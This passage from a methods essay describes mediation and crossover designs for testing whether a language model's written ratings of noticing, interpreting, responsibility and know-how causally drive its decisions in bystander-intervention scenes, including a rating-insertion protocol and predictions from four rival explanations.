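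Imai and colleagues suggest a way to avoid carry-over when studying hiring discrimination. Researchers would collect real résumés from Black applicants, make copies that differ only in their White-sounding names, and send the two versions to different employers. This would change the applicants' apparent race while keeping their qualifications at their actual level.

### Encouragement designs

Researchers often can't set a mental state exactly, but they can push it in one direction. In the parallel encouragement design, they randomize X and also randomly encourage a higher M, a lower M or neither. If M is anxiety, they might encourage a higher M by asking people to write about an event that made them anxious.

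The encouragement must affect the outcome only through M, and it must not move anyone's M in the opposite direction from the one intended. A writing task could violate both assumptions, because it may hint at the study's purpose and because expressing anxiety relieves it in some people. If the assumptions hold, the design gives a range for the indirect effect among people whose M responds to the encouragement. In the simulated population, that range was 0.089 to 0.686 with the negative story.

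The crossover encouragement design switches X for the second test and encourages a random group of people to return to their earlier M. It identifies the indirect effect exactly, but only for people who would return to their earlier M if encouraged and not otherwise. This requires that M and Y are binary, that nothing carries over from the first test to the second, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are encouraged to do.

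### Rerunning a language model

A crossover is much easier with a language model, because researchers can take the responsibility rating the model gave after the serious description and insert it into a new conversation about the mild one. If the interface keeps no memory between conversations, nothing else from the first one carries over.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) used a similar replacement with a model that makes navigation decisions from images. It replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed text taken from the model's earlier outputs and left the images and instructions unchanged.

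Two runs with the same prompt may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and therefore the rounding errors in its arithmetic. Researchers can run the conditions in random order, so that load doesn't differ systematically between them.

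Companies also restrict what researchers can change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature or supply the beginning of its reply. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request that both edits an earlier message and sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. Researchers can avoid this restriction by inserting a complete rating and sending back no reasoning.

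Some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, don't allow users to turn reasoning off. The model's reasoning before its rating might then influence the decision in an ordinary conversation but be missing from the edited one. Researchers can correct for this by removing the reasoning from the comparison runs too and reinserting the original rating.

### When an inserted rating does more than change the number

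If a model writes no reasoning first, an inserted rating of 4 gives it the same text as a 4 it wrote itself. Consistency is therefore mainly a concern for ratings the model would rarely give.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between options such as indie and blockbuster games. They inserted an earlier answer and asked for a final one. In 28% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted answer but later identified it as its own. An inserted responsibility rating could therefore have no effect either because such ratings don't matter to the decision or because the model rejected that particular rating.

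An unlikely rating could also make the decision more random. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that five language models were each more certain about the next token when reading their own text than when reading another model's. It attributes part of this difference to how unexpected the latest token was. If a model normally helps 90% of the time, added randomness alone would lower that rate.

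Researchers can guard against this by using only ratings that the model sometimes gives to similar scenes, and by both raising and lowering them. If responsibility has a real effect, raising and lowering its rating should move the probability of helping in opposite directions, whereas randomness would move it toward 50% in both cases.

The situation should also be one where the model doesn't already strongly favor one action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, inserting text in favor of the second-choice action always changed the preferred action when the probability of the model's eventual choice was below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the inserted text changed the preferred action in only 62.5% of cases.

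Even successfully replacing a written step may leave the internal step unchanged. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) altered the internal state behind a safety judgment while keeping the written judgment fixed. The change made the model more inclined in all 60 test cases to judge that an action should be blocked, but did not reliably affect which action the model then preferred. A model's judgment and its action can therefore depend on partly separate internal states, and editing the written judgment may not change either state.

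Asking for a rating also changes the state researchers are trying to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own emotions were more closely related to their internal state after the rating question than to their state before it. Spencer and colleagues warn that measuring a mental process in people can likewise start or prevent it. Researchers should therefore ask only for the decision in some runs.

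### A protocol for the bystander chain

Researchers could apply these ideas to the five steps with scenes in which they vary each cue independently:

| Step | Cue | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | the cry for help is loud or faint | how much the cry stood out |
| Interpret | onlookers look alarmed or calm | how serious the event is |
| Accept responsibility | someone else is officially in charge, or nobody is | how responsible you would feel |
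| Know how to help | you have had first aid training, or you have not | how sure you would be of what to do |
| None (null path) | the street is attractive or shabby | how pleasant the street is |

The manipulation in the last row should not affect helping. It uses a favorable or unfavorable judgment because a neutral detail, such as the day of the week, would not reveal a general tendency to give positive answers.

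Similar cues have influenced people. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment in which making the size of the audience more obvious led more bystanders to report bullying. They note that such designs have done less to get people to confront a bully or comfort a victim, so the decision question should specify the kind of help.

The protocol has five parts:

1. The model reads one of the 32 versions of a scene, gives the five ratings and says whether it would help.
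2. In a new conversation with the same version, researchers reinsert its ratings up to a randomly chosen one. They change that rating in half of these runs and keep it in the other half. The model then gives any remaining ratings and decides again.
3. In some runs, the replacement is the rating that the model gave when the matching cue was reversed. This estimates the indirect effect through the written rating.
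4. Other runs ask only for the decision, or ask for it first. When the decision comes first, researchers reverse it in half of the runs before asking for the ratings.
5. A human sample reads the same scenes and answers the same questions.

When a model helps about half the time, comparing two conditions with a margin of error of ±5 percentage points requires about 770 runs in each. Results from one scene apply only to that scene, so researchers should spread the runs over many scenes.

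Replacing a person's rating is harder. Researchers could show participants a list of their answers with one altered, or encourage a different rating, for example with a sentence stressing that everyone present shares responsibility. The language model should get the same list or sentence, so that researchers don't mistake a difference in method for a difference in reasoning.

### What four rivals predict

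In a working chain, each step is used to produce the next. A decide-first system chooses and then adds ratings that fit the choice. Possibly, one general evaluation of the scene produces both the ratings and the decision. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this more plausible, because steering one shared internal representation shifted several kinds of judgment. Finally, the model may recall the published theory and answer accordingly. Wang lists similar alternative explanations and suggests swapping outcomes as a test.

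The predictions for a working chain assume that the model treats its written ratings as its judgments:

| Test | Working chain | Decision first | One general evaluation | Recalled theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in charge, instead of someone else | more helping | more helping | more helping | more helping |
| Same change, effect on the street rating | none | none | higher rating | none |
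| Raise the responsibility rating | more helping | no change | slightly more helping | more helping |
| Raise the street rating | no change | no change | slightly more helping | no change |
| Remove the person in charge, but keep the knowledge rating fixed | no change | more helping | more helping | no change |
| Reverse the decision, then ask for ratings | ratings stay the same | step ratings change to fit | all ratings change | either |
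| Use an unfamiliar setting | same pattern | same pattern | same pattern | weaker pattern, unless the model applies the theory there too |

The protocol also changes the ratings because changing the responsibility cue alone increases helping under all four, and the cue's effect on the street rating distinguishes only the general evaluation from the others. In an invented example, raising the responsibility rating from 2 to 4 increases helping from 40% to 60%, while the same change to the street rating increases it from 50% to 51%. With the knowledge rating fixed, removing the person in charge raises helping by 2 points instead of 20. These results would be strong evidence against a decide-first system and against one general evaluation.

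A working chain and recalled theory would both remain possible explanations. An unfamiliar setting helps separate them only if the model fails to recognize the theory or doesn't apply it there. If the model has learned the theory as a general rule, no result in the table distinguishes the two.

The human sample can provide further evidence, because people don't always follow the published chain. In Karasavva and Mikami's study of cyberbullying, responsibility did not predict knowing what to do. If people depart from the chain in these scenes and the language model follows it exactly, the model is more likely to be recalling it. If both follow it, the comparison doesn't help show whether the model is recalling it.

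Finding no effect of the responsibility rating would also be ambiguous. A decide-first system would ignore the rating, but so would a model with a working internal chain that doesn't use the written number. Reversing the decision may not distinguish the two, because a model with a working chain might also adjust its ratings to justify a choice it appears to have made. People sometimes defend choices they never made, which doesn't show that they lacked reasons for their real ones.
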